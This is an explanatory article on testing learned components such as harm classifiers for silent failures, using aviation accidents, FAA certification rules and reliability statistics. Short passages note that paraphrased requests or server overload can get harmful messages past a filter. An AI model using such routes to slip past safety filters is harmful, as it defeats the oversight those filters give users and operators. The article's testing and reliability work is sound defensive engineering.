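# Testing learned components before use for failures that stay hidden until they are needed

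## Latent failures and how learned components differ from mechanical ones

A latent failure, which some engineers call a hidden failure, is one that nobody detects when it occurs. Latent failures mostly affect functions that stand idle, such as fire extinguishers, emergency brakes and alarms, where a broken device looks the same as a working one until somebody needs it. Engineers find these failures by deliberately testing the function before they release the device and at intervals during its working life. Latent failures now also occur in learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. For example, a neural network that screens messages for harmful content may have stopped flagging anything, and no one would notice while it received only ordinary messages.

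The takeoff warning system on McDonnell Douglas MD-80 airliners can fail without pilots noticing until they need it. According to *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP*, a report by Spain's air accident commission (CIAIAC), a horn sounds and a synthetic voice names the problem when the aircraft is on the ground, both throttle levers are forward, and at least one of seven items (including the flaps, slats and parking brake) is in the wrong state for takeoff. Pilots who set up the aircraft correctly never hear the warning. Over a thousand correct takeoffs, a working horn would stay silent every time, and so would a horn with no power. The silence shows the pilots that the horn gives no false alarms, but it doesn't help them tell whether the horn works.

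On 20 August 2008, the crew of a Spanair MD-82 tried to take off from Madrid with the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that add lift at low speed, still retracted. The aircraft crashed immediately, and 154 people died. The cockpit voice recorder had picked up no horn or voice from the warning system. Investigators could not reliably establish why the system had failed, according to Aviation Safety Network's summary of their findings. Spanair's manual told crews to test the system only before the first flight of the day, and the investigators thought it very likely that this crew had not tested it during the stopover in Madrid, according to La Voz de Lanzarote's *One year since the accident that took the lives of 154 people*.

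A demand is an occasion on which someone needs the function. In Madrid, it came when the pilots pushed the throttles forward with the flaps retracted. Exposure time is the longest time a latent failure can exist before a test would reveal it. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for aircraft makers, defines it as the time between one moment when people know that an item works and the next. A proof test is a periodic test that exercises a function to reveal latent failures, so that someone can repair them. Much of a preflight check, which the crew goes through before takeoff, only confirms settings, but some items, such as pushing the throttles forward at the gate to hear the horn, are proof tests with an interval of one flight. Doing this test before every flight, instead of only before the first flight of the day, cuts the exposure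 time from a day's flying to a single flight.

In a similar incident at Lanzarote a year earlier, an MD-83 took off with flaps and slats retracted and rolled repeatedly from side to side, at times to about 60 degrees, before it gained enough speed for the crew to recover and land. The horn had stayed silent because an open circuit breaker caused the warning system to receive the signal for an aircraft already in the air, where the horn does not operate. CIAIAC traced the open breaker to a maintenance check the night before, so the exposure time ran from that check to the takeoff. A test of the horn at the gate would have exposed the fault.

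### Preflight checks and hidden functions

Pilots inspected their aircraft from the beginning, but the written checklist became standard only after a crash. On 30 October 1935 the prototype of Boeing's four-engined bomber, the Model 299, climbed too steeply out of Wright Field in Ohio, stalled and crashed. Its pilot, Major Ployer Hill, and Boeing's test pilot Leslie Tower died of their injuries. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935) reports that the board of inquiry attributed the crash to locked elevator and rudder controls. The position of the elevator lock still let the pilots take their seats and take off, and its effect grew only with speed. The board thought a pilot was unlikely to discover the lock in time.

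Walter Boyne writes in *The Checklist* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013) that pilots ordinarily moved the controls before takeoff as a precaution, but apparently nobody did so that morning. After the crash, the Army Air Corps recognised that pilots could no longer rely on memory alone, and it introduced checklists for takeoff, flight and landing. Army regulations of 1911 had already required the pilot and the mechanic to inspect the aircraft separately before each flight, and a British squadron's 1918 notes on the Bristol Fighter were close to a modern checklist.

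*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), by Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines, gives a general account of which items need such checks. It reduces scheduled maintenance to four kinds of task: inspecting an item for signs of approaching failure, reworking it before it reaches an age limit, discarding it at an age limit, and looking for failures that have already happened unnoticed. The last task is for what Nowlan and Heap call hidden functions, whose loss the crew would not notice during its normal duties. An engine's fire detector, for example, runs all the time but gives no sign when it stops working, and the extinguisher does nothing until it is needed. Losing either has no direct effect on the flight but makes a later fire much worse, so Nowlan and Heap judged hidden failures by the multiple failures they make possible.

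People may stop checking a function even when they know it needs checking. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-82 crashed at Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted and its takeoff warning system without electrical power. Two weeks later McDonnell Douglas advised operators to test the system before each flight. By May 1988 every US operator had added the test to its checklist, Defense Daily reports, but the checklist for the Spanair aircraft did not reflect the advice. After the Spanair crash at Madrid, the European regulator found that some operators were running the test less often than the manufacturer had intended, and made it compulsory before every flight. The FAA repeated that finding in *Importance of Standard Operating Procedures (SOP)* (2008) and reported 49 accidents and incidents worldwide since 1968 in which the wrong takeoff configuration played a part.

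### The FAA rule of 2024

Until recently, US regulations did not stop the FAA from certifying an airliner with a latent failure that could destroy it if one more failure occurred. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule in force since 26 September 2024, closed that gap for new designs of transport aircraft. It covers significant latent failures, which are those that would produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition in combination with one or more specific failures or events.

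Under paragraph 25.1309(b)(4), the manufacturer must eliminate each significant latent failure as far as practical. Where that is impractical, it must minimise the latency, the time the failure can stay hidden. Neither requirement applies if the system would meet its safety targets even with the latent failure already present. In its guidance, the FAA prefers a monitor that announces the failure, because the failure is then no longer latent. Without such a monitor, the designer should shorten the exposure time, preferably with pilot checks or automatic tests at power-up rather than maintenance at long intervals. The agency calls periodic checks undesirable wherever a practical and reliable monitor could be used instead.

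Paragraph (b)(5) covers catastrophes that need just two failures, either of which could stay latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further fault tolerance is impractical and that, with any one latent failure already present, the remaining probability of catastrophe is "remote", defined as something that should not happen to each aircraft in its lifetime but may happen several times across a fleet. The probabilities of the latent failures that combine with each active failure must also add up to no more than 1/1000.

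The more probable the latent failure is, the rarer the active failure must be, because a catastrophic condition must also be "extremely improbable", which the guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. If the latent failure has a probability of 1/1000, the active failure may occur no more than about once in a million flight hours. If the active failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the probability of the latent failure must be no more than 1/10,000. Because the probability of a latent failure grows with exposure time, limiting that probability in effect limits the exposure time.

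The FAA first proposed the 1/1000 limit for every significant latent failure. Garmin, an avionics maker, objected that a failure that does harm only in combination with three or four others would face the same limit as a failure that needs only one other. The FAA agreed. It kept the limit as law in (b)(5) and left it in the guidance as one acceptable way to meet (b)(4).

Paragraph (e) makes the necessary checks mandatory as "certification maintenance requirements", which are part of the aircraft's approved limitations. Not every check needs that status. The FAA's draft circular *Certification Maintenance Requirements* would let manufacturers take credit for crew checks and automatic power-up tests, provided someone controls and maintains those tests over the aircraft's life.

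### What changes when the component is learned

All of this assumes that a part works when it leaves the factory and may stop working later, at a rate someone can estimate. Learned components differ from such parts in several ways.

A trained model is a large file of numbers, its weights, and a program that combines them with an input to compute an output. Using the weights does not degrade them, and an exact copy made ten years later holds the same numbers. In machinery, too, Nowlan and Heap found that the reliability of most complex items does not vary directly with age. But a relay has a failure rate per hour, and the weights themselves have none, although the hardware that stores them and the people who configure it do.

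A learned component's output also depends on the whole input. The takeoff horn monitors seven items, each right or wrong, so a mechanic could test all 128 combinations. A text classifier that reads 1,000 word fragments, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10^5000 possible inputs. It may catch a dangerous request on its own and miss the same request in the middle of a long contract. Sounding the horn at the gate tests much of the circuit that a real demand would use, but flagging one test message gives direct evidence only about that message, and how far the result extends to others is an open question.

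A learned component can also give different answers to the same input by chance. Many language models choose each word by a random draw, called sampling. The model gives every candidate word i a score z_i, and the software picks that word with a probability proportional to exp(z_i/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a filter writes its verdict as one word and, for a harmful message, scores "harmful" at 2 and "harmless" at 1. At a temperature of 1, it answers "harmful" 73% of the time, so it misses the same message about one time in four even though nothing is broken. At 0.5, it answers "harmful" 88% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. A single answer is therefore too little evidence to tell whether the filter is dependable or has changed.

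Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice of words but not all of the variation. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can alter its last digits. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model performs billions of such operations. A busy server groups requests from many users into batches, and the software may split its sums differently depending on the batch size or the processor. This usually has no visible effect, but when two words have almost equal scores, a change in a late digit can reverse their order. Each word the model produces becomes part of its input, so the rest of the answer may then change too. The user sees different replies to identical requests but can't see the server load that led to them. Engineers can keep the order of summation the same at any load, though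 this usually makes the model slower.

The last difference is that a hosted model's name does not identify a fixed component. Customers who use the model over the internet see only the name, which covers the weights, a standing set of instructions (the system prompt), filters on inputs and outputs, and serving software with its own settings for temperature and numerical precision. The provider can change any of these without changing the name, and researchers have measured such changes in practice. An evaluation therefore covers the combination of these parts in use on the day of the test.

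### Built-in and acquired faults

Which test can find a fault depends largely on when the fault arises. A built-in fault is present in the trained model from the start. For example, a harm classifier may always pass requests in a language that was rare in its training data, or the vision model behind an emergency brake may never recognise a person lying in the road. An acquired fault arises after evaluation. For example, a memory error may corrupt some of the weights, or an engineer may switch off a filter while repairing something else and forget to switch it on again, much as somebody left the breaker open on the aircraft at Lanzarote.

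Aviation has a rough counterpart to this distinction. The FAA distinguishes failures from development errors, which are mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. It accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, so manufacturers rely on disciplined review of the requirements and design. Such review works poorly for learned components. If a classifier passes text in a certain language, no engineer wrote that rule, so a reviewer has no faulty line to find. This leaves mostly testing with many varied inputs.

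Engineers can best find built-in faults in the pre-deployment test, which they run once before releasing a version. They can run thousands of test demands at that stage, meaning artificial demands with a known correct response. Repeating the same demands later adds little, because they will miss the same blind spots, so finding more built-in faults requires new inputs. Even a large pre-deployment test cannot reveal acquired faults, which arise after release. The operator therefore has to keep testing for them, and the interval between tests sets the exposure time.

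Two kinds of repeated test serve that purpose. A change test checks whether the component is still the one that was evaluated, for instance by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights with a stored value. It can reveal a wrong version or a corrupted file, but it cannot detect built-in faults, because an unchanged model still has them. A per-session test is a short test run at the start of each period of use or during it. It sends a few test demands through the working system and checks for the correct response. It can catch the disabled filter even when the weights are intact, but it will find a built-in fault only if one of the test demands falls in the blind spot.

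Some cases do not fit neatly into either group. When a provider replaces a model, the new version's blind spots are built in, but for a customer who evaluated the old version, they are acquired faults. A change test can show that customer that something is different, but finding out what is wrong with the replacement requires a new pre-deployment test. Changing inputs can also make a built-in fault look acquired. If people start to phrase harmful requests in new slang and the classifier misses them, the weakness was there from the start, but nobody had yet encountered it.

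Testing before use also differs from monitoring live outputs, where the operator watches how the component responds to real inputs. Monitoring works well for functions in constant use, but for rare demands it is slow, and the operator learns from real misses. Suppose a working classifier flags one message in a thousand. A thousand messages without a flag tell the operator little, since a working classifier would produce such a run 37% of the time. That chance falls to 5% only after about 3,000 messages, and by then a failed classifier has let through about three messages that it should have stopped. A test demand could have exposed the failure before the first of them.

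The monitors that the FAA prefers to periodic checks look for the fault itself, so they can find it before the component is needed. Software that continually compares the loaded weights with a stored fingerprint would come close to this for one kind of acquired fault, a change in the weights. Built-in faults involve no such change for a monitor to detect. A monitor can also fail silently, as the takeoff warning system meant to catch crew mistakes did in Madrid, so it needs testing too.

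## How test interval and coverage determine the chance of failure on demand

Testing more often, or with a better test, shortens the exposure time. This lowers the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a function fails when someone needs it.

Suppose a component develops dangerous faults at a constant rate of λ per year. A test every τ years reveals any fault present, and someone repairs it at once. A fault is equally likely to begin at any moment between two tests, so it lasts τ/2 years on average. With λ faults a year, the component is failed for a fraction λτ/2 of the time, which is also the probability that it is failed when a demand comes at a random moment.

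Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, their course slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, reach the same result from the exponential law. With a constant failure rate λ, the chance that the component has failed within a time t of its last test is 1 − e^(−λt). Its average over a test interval of length τ is 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ). When λτ is small, the chance of failure rises almost linearly from zero just after one test to about λτ just before the next, so the average is about λτ/2, half the peak. According to SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), a Norwegian guide to safety systems in the oil and gas industry, a system whose average chance of failure meets its target can still exceed that target just before each test.

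### What the formula assumes

The straight-line shortcut is accurate only when λτ is small. *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) uses it when λτ is below 0.1. With a fault rate of one a year and one test a year, the shortcut gives an average chance of failure on demand of 0.5, but the exact average is 0.37, because a component that has already failed cannot fail again.

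For λτ/2 to hold, demands must also arrive independently of faults. For example, a harm filter might time out and pass every message whenever its server is overloaded. An attacker who floods the server with harmful messages would then both cause the fault and supply the demands, so the chance of failure would be far above λτ/2.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives a rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1, so that testing reveals failures before a real demand occurs. A filter that receives one harmful message a day breaks this rule even if the operator tests it daily. The formula still gives the share of harmful messages that get through, but the operator can't expect to catch a fault before it does damage. If the operator tests monthly, a fault lasts about 15 days on average and lets through about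 15 harmful messages.

The last assumptions concern the test itself. *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, calls a test perfect if its conditions match those of a real demand, it reveals every dangerous hidden failure without causing new ones, and the repair leaves the component as good as new. The paper considers these conditions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough to the truth. *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests*, by Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck (2016), calls the assumption that tests reveal every such failure overly optimistic for many plants, where creating a real emergency as a test would be impractical or dangerous.

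### When the test misses some faults

Let C be the test coverage, the fraction of dangerous latent failures that the regular test would reveal. The component then has two streams of faults. Those that the test can reveal arrive at a rate of Cλ and last τ/2 on average. The rest arrive at a rate of (1 − C)λ and persist until a full overhaul, which takes place every T years and finds everything, so they last T/2. Adding the two gives

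average probability of failure on demand ≈ Cλτ/2 + (1 − C)λT/2.

The test interval τ appears only in the first term, so more frequent testing can reduce that term to almost zero but does not change the second.

HSE illustrates this with invented figures for a shutdown valve. The valve develops 0.016 dangerous faults a year, and the plant stops for a full test only every four years, so the chance of failure on demand is 0.032. Operators can also check that the valve is not stuck by moving it a short way while the plant runs. Doing this every three months would reveal a little over half of the faults and cut the chance of failure on demand to 0.015. Even hourly checks could not cut it below 0.014, because a partial movement cannot show whether the valve closes fully.

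The effect of small gaps in coverage also grows over time. In Green and Bell's example of a component tested yearly, reducing coverage from 100% to 90% nearly doubles the average probability of failure on demand over ten years, and reducing it to 50% multiplies that probability by more than five.

To estimate C, Rausand and Lundteigen list the ways a valve can fail, multiply each one's share of all dangerous failures by the chance that the test would reveal it, and add the results. They then reduce the total to allow for unreliable test readings. Their sample figures for a partial valve test give about 58%. The operator of a harm filter could make a similar list (filter switched off, wrong version loaded, weights corrupted), but would have to guess most of the shares without its own failure record.

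Coverage also has two meanings, which Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish: the share of faults that a test can reveal, or the chance that it detects a fault that is present. The difference matters a great deal for components whose output varies from run to run. Suppose a daily test has 90% coverage. If it always catches nine of ten kinds of fault and never catches the tenth, faults of the tenth kind persist until the overhaul. If each test instead has an independent 90% chance of catching any fault, a fault missed today will probably be caught tomorrow, and faults last about 0.6 days on average. The formula above assumes the first meaning. Using a coverage figure measured in the second sense would make the test look much worse than it is, and the opposite mistake would hide a serious gap in what the test can detect.

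### A worked example

The table compares several ways of testing a hypothetical learned component that acquires one dangerous fault a year, such as a disabled filter. The last two columns give the same quantity, first as hours a year in the failed state and then as a probability.

| Regular test | Coverage | Full evaluation | Hours failed per year | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
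| Monthly | 100% | not needed | 365 | 0.042 |
| Daily | 100% | not needed | 12 | 0.0014 |
| Hourly | 100% | not needed | 0.5 | 0.00006 |
| Daily | 90% | yearly | 449 | 0.051 |
| Hourly | 90% | yearly | 438 | 0.050 |
| Daily | 90% | every three months | 120 | 0.014 |
| Daily | 99% | yearly | 56 | 0.0064 |

With a perfect test, testing more often greatly reduces the chance of failure on demand, although even daily testing leaves it above the 1/1000 that the FAA allows for latent failures in its two-failure cases. A daily test with 90% coverage leaves a higher chance of failure than a perfect monthly test. Of its 449 failed hours a year, 438 come from the tenth of faults it cannot detect. Going from daily to hourly testing takes 24 times as many tests and saves only about ten hours a year. Running the full evaluation every three months saves over 300, and raising coverage to 99% saves nearly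 400.

These figures are correct only if the full evaluation finds every fault that the daily test misses. If it just uses more inputs of the same kind as the daily test, it may miss some of the same faults, which will then remain until a real demand exposes them.

### Built-in faults add a constant term

So far the component starts out sound and acquires faults later. To include built-in faults, let b be the share of real demands that the model gets wrong in the state in which its maker released it, and let U be the average probability of failure from acquired faults, as calculated above. If an acquired fault disables the function completely, the component misses every demand for a fraction U of the time and a share b of demands for the rest. The total is U + (1 − U)b, or

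probability of failure on demand ≈ b + (1 − b)U.

Golay's MIT lecture notes, *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)* (2005), use the same formula for standby equipment, with the constant representing existing defects that the tests do not probe. SINTEF's method also adds a term for "test independent failures". In *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a fire detector in the wrong place, which may not respond to a fire no matter how often people test it. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* similarly separates software that is ready, which fails with a constant probability at each demand, from software that has hung or is still resetting, which fails every time.

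Golay's numerical example sets the constant at 0.02. For a harm classifier, this would mean missing 2% of harmful messages even when nothing has broken. In the worked example, the total chance of failure on demand is 0.0213 with a perfect daily test and 0.0201 with hourly testing. No test schedule can reduce it below 0.02.

Some engineers object to giving software a failure probability at all. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, dispute the claim that the statistics of random hardware failures can also predict software failures. They note that the general safety standard IEC 61508 accepts such methods, while the aviation software standard DO-178C rejects them. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* replies that a program that fails on a certain input will always fail on it, but that input may arrive at random.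 This is a good defence of b, the share of arriving demands that the model gets wrong, but it also means that b depends on the mix of demands.

Repeating the same test cannot lower b, and after the first run it adds almost no evidence about it. Suppose b is 0.02 and an operator sends the same ten harmful messages every day. The chance that all ten fall outside the blind spots is 0.98^10, or 82%, and if they do, the classifier will pass every day for years. (If the model samples its answers, repetition does help to measure how often it misses those ten messages, but it gives no information about others.)

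Now suppose the operator draws ten fresh messages each day, at random from the same mix as the real ones. Each has an independent 2% chance of landing in a blind spot, so after 15 days the chance that the classifier has caught all 150 different messages is only 5%. A clean record would then be fair evidence that b is below 0.02. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list points out that such testing presumes a fixed mix of inputs and a constant probability of failure, so the evidence weakens if users change what they send or the provider changes the model. Testing with fresh inputs only measures b, and someone must correct the faults it exposes to lower b, usually by changing the model.

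### What repair means for a trained model

The process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, as quoted by Green and Bell, defines a proof test as one that finds hidden failures so that a repair can restore the system to an "as new" condition, or as close to it as practical. A technician who frees a sticking valve may still leave it with worn seals. Reloading a trained model can come much closer to "as new". If the operator keeps a copy of the evaluated weights and checks its digital fingerprint before loading it, the restored model has exactly the weights that the evaluators tested.

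The operator must also restore the prompt, filters and settings around the model. The repair won't last if the cause of the failure remains, such as a faulty memory chip that then corrupts the new copy. Reloading the model does not change b.

Retraining can remove a blind spot, but it does not restore the old component. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* treats changed software as a new item, because reliability engineers do not count a design change as a repair. The argument seems at least as strong for a trained model. A programmer who corrects one line can often trace which functions depend on it, but retraining a classifier on examples from a language it used to miss may change millions of weights. An engineer cannot tell by reading those weights whether the classifier still catches everything it caught before.

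With hardware, this distinction rarely matters. Gabriel and colleagues treat a thorough workshop overhaul as mathematically the same as replacement with a new device, since either removes all latent failures. A new valve of the same type should fail at about the same rate as the old one, so the old records still apply. A retrained model has its own value of b, which may be higher or lower than before. Rerunning the old test demands will quickly show whether the model has lost any of the abilities they cover. But if the engineers trained it on the demands that the previous version failed, success on those demands is only weak evidence that it will handle similar ones, so they need fresh inputs to judge the new version.

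### Faults that arrive with updates

The constant failure rate λ is probably the weakest part of the model for a learned component. SINTEF concedes that a constant rate may be a simplification even for some hardware. Its handbook explains that software faults exist from the moment someone writes the incorrect code, and that people can introduce more when they modify the system. These faults do not depend on the system's age. Random memory errors may occur at a fairly steady rate, but faults such as a disabled filter or a wrong version appear when someone changes the system.

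Suppose a team releases an update every month, and each update has a one in twelve chance of disabling the filter. That still averages one fault a year. If the releases fall at random times of day, a perfect daily test gives the 0.0014 in the table. But if the team tests at nine in the morning and releases at ten, every fault lasts 23 hours and the figure nearly doubles, to 0.0026. If the team tests immediately after each release, a fault lasts only minutes, so twelve tests a year give a lower chance of failure than 365 daily tests.

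Customers of a hosted model often can't time their tests this way, because the provider may update it without telling them. They have to test at regular intervals and use a rough guess for λ, which they can improve with researchers' measurements of how often hosted models change. A wrong guess affects the comparison between test plans less than it affects the figures themselves. Doubling λ doubles every probability in the table, at least while λτ and (1 − C)λT stay small, and leaves the plans in the same order. Since b doesn't depend on λ, better testing for acquired faults helps more when λ is higher.

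## Pre-deployment testing: how many simulated demands are enough

The developer measures b, the share of real demands that a model gets wrong from the start, by sending it test demands before release and counting the failures. Ideally there are none, and the developer then needs to know how many successes in a row are enough.

If a component fails each demand independently with probability p, it passes n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1/1000, it passes 100 demands in a row 90% of the time, so 100 successes are poor evidence that p is lower. It passes 2,995 in a row just under 5% of the time. A developer who sees no failures in 2,995 demands can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1/1000.

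For other targets, (1 − p)^n must be at most α, where 1 − α is the confidence, so n must be at least ln α / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so 95% confidence requires about 3/p tests. A limit of 1/100 requires 299 tests, and a limit of 1/10,000 requires 29,956. The 95% describes the test, not the particular component. It means that at most one in twenty components with a p of 1/1000 or worse would pass the test for that limit.

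### When a test demand fails

A single failure considerably raises the number of tests needed. The probability that a bad component would fail no more than once in n tests, (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), must now be at most 0.05. For a limit of 1/1000, that takes 4,742 tests. With two failures, it takes about 6,300. If the developer stops at 2,995 tests with one failure, the result supports only a limit of about 0.0016.

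The developer should choose the number of permitted failures in advance. Suppose a team plans for 2,995 clean tests, sees one failure, and runs another 1,747 to reach 4,742. A component with a p of exactly 1/1000 then has two chances to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Retraining after each failed test is worse. If a team tries ten versions, all with a p of 1/1000, the chance that at least one passes a 2,995-demand test is 40%.

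The test also rejects many good components. One that fails once in 10,000 demands, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 tests. To pass 95% of the time, a component would have to fail no more than about once in 58,000 demands.

### What the bound requires

The calculation is simple, but its conditions are hard to meet for a learned component. The first condition is that the test demands come from the same mix as the real ones. Suppose 2% of the harmful messages sent to a filter are in a language whose harmful messages it always misses. A random sample of 2,995 real harmful messages would include about 60 of these. A test set written in English would include none, so the developer could claim a failure limit of 1/1000 for a filter that misses one harmful message in 50.

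Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, warn that test sets may be biased or contain too few critical situations. They add that ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated driving, requires data that approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting them. If the developer knows the real share of each language, it can test each one separately and weight the results, but the shares may change after release. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that traditional machine learning assumes one fixed distribution of inputs, and that its algorithms and theory break down when the distribution changes. With a harm filter, people sending harmful messages also look for the ones it misses.

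The trials must also be independent. If a developer makes 3,000 test messages by filling in 30 templates, and the filter tends to catch or miss all the messages from a template together, the 3,000 messages may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. Tests that all run on one quiet night share the same server conditions, so they can't show how the filter behaves under load.

The developer also needs a person or program to judge each response correctly. This is easy when the component is a filter that labels messages "harmful" or "harmless" and the correct labels are known, but harder when it is a model that writes free text. If the judge notices only 80% of failures, the developer needs 3,744 clean tests instead of 2,995. If the judge wrongly marks one in 1,000 correct responses as a failure, there is a 95% chance that it will report at least one failure in 2,995 tests of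 a perfect component. A person can recheck the few responses that an automatic judge marks as failures, but rechecking the thousands it marks as successes takes far more work.

The component must stay the same throughout the test and afterwards. If a provider replaces a hosted model after the first 2,000 demands, the developer has tested two components. The 2,000 demands without a failure support an upper limit of 0.0015 on the old model's failure probability, and the other 995 support a weaker limit of 0.003 for its replacement.

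### New inputs or repeated samples

When a model samples its answers, the developer can spend the budget on new inputs or on sending the same inputs again. Suppose it sends m different inputs k times each. Input i has its own failure probability p_i. Let σ_b² be the variance of p_i between inputs, and σ_w² the average variance of single results within one input, p_i(1 − p_i). The variance of the measured failure rate is then

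σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mk).

The total number of runs is mk, so the second term is constant when the number of runs is fixed. The first term depends only on m. If every run takes the same resources, the most precise plan is therefore to use each input once.

The table compares three ways to use 1,000 runs to test two hypothetical filters that both miss 2% of harmful messages. The erratic filter has a one-in-five chance of missing any message in a particular tenth of them, and it never misses the rest, so σ_b² is 0.0036 and σ_w² is 0.016. The filter with fixed blind spots always misses the same 2% of messages, so σ_b² is 0.0196 and σ_w² is zero. The figures are standard errors in percentage points, which give the typical size of the error in the measured rate.

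| Inputs × repeats | Erratic filter | Filter with fixed blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 100 × 10 | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| 10 × 100 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

With ten inputs, the typical error is at least about as large as the 2% that the developer is trying to measure, even for the erratic filter, where most of the variance is within inputs. The same caution applies to the zero-failure bound. If a developer sends 300 inputs ten times each and sees 3,000 successes, it is safest to count these as 300 trials, which supports a limit of 1/100.

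Repeats become worthwhile when new inputs are expensive. If a new input costs c times as much as a run, the best number of repeats is the square root of cσ_w²/σ_b². Suppose an expert charges $1 to write and label a message, a run costs one cent, and the budget is $1,000. For the erratic filter, about 21 repeats is best, which cuts the standard error from 0.44 to 0.23 points. For the filter with fixed blind spots, the same plan slightly increases the error, because the repeats add no information and leave less money for new inputs.

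Real language models vary in both ways. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five small open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response, but 74% did so at least once in 10,000 samples. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. One model looked safer than another after a few samples per request, but not after 1,000.

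Angell and colleagues also had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. Paraphrasing could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. They estimated that Phi-4 would respond harmfully to one request about once in a million times, but to its most dangerous paraphrase 19% of the time. A thousand samples of the original wording would almost certainly have included no harmful responses.

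Repeating a request shows how often that particular request fails, which the average failure rate across requests can hide. A request with a failure probability of 1/1000 looks safe in a short test, but a user who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If users can retry freely, the developer needs to know the failure rate of the worst inputs as well as the average.

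### Failure rates too low to test directly

The number of failure-free tests required is three divided by the target failure rate, so it becomes very large for the most critical functions. The same arithmetic applies to failures per hour or per mile. To show that a driving function causes fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a developer would need 300 million miles without one. That would take 100 cars about 14 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. A target of one failure in a billion hours, like the one for catastrophic failure conditions in airliners, requires three billion hours without a failure. A thousand copies running in parallel would need over 340 years.

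Such requirements led to two well-known papers in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly establish the reliability of life-critical software. They also found that models that predict reliability from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs still required excessive testing. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, and considered such reliability even harder to demonstrate than to achieve. A program might fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody could show this by running it. IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but according to Daniels and Tudor it also acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate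 ultra-high reliability that way.

One way around the problem is to combine several less reliable components. If two versions each fail on one demand in 10,000, and they fail independently, both fail on only one in 100 million. A developer could test each version with about 30,000 demands and multiply the resulting upper limits on their failure rates. Butler and Finelli, however, doubted that separately written programs fail independently. If a tenth of each version's failures come from demands on which both fail, they fail together once in 100,000 demands, a thousand times as often as the multiplication suggests.

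The same assumption matters in work on learned perception. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) studied obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. They proposed dividing the possible camera images into classes according to how the network processes them, and sampling images to put an upper limit on the network's remaining error rate. Their design has three subsystems, each with two channels, and the train goes to a safe state unless all three subsystems agree. They calculated a hazard rate below one per ten million hours, low enough in their view to certify freight trains at up to 120 km/h. For faster trains, they found no reliable published failure rates for camera-based detection.

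The calculation requires the redundant channels to fail independently. That is plausible when a camera breaks, but less so when the cause is fog, low sun or an obstacle that was rare in every channel's training data. Peleska and colleagues suggest adding sensors of other types, such as radar, which should make the channels less likely to fail together. Testing the whole system on the same difficult scenes would show how often they still do, though a very low joint failure rate is again hard to measure directly.

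### Adding prior evidence

Littlewood and Strigini's argument concerns what testing can show by itself. Bayesian methods combine the test results with what an assessor already believes about p, based on, for example, careful development or the record of similar components. The conclusion depends heavily on this prior belief. If the assessor initially considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely, then after n successes the chance that the next n demands also succeed is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half.

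An assessor usually can't justify a complete prior distribution for p, the probability of failure per demand, but may be able to defend one statement about it. Suppose she is 90% confident before testing that p is at most 1/10,000. The least favourable prior consistent with this puts the remaining 10% just above 1/1000, where a bad component is most likely to pass the test. With that prior, she needs 830 clean tests to be 95% confident that p is no more than 1/1000, compared with 2,995 for the classical bound. If she is only 50% confident before testing, she needs 3,270.

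*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate worst-case probabilities, over a collection of inference problems, that software will keep operating without failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies a conservative approach to tests that may not be independent, so it would suit test messages written from templates.

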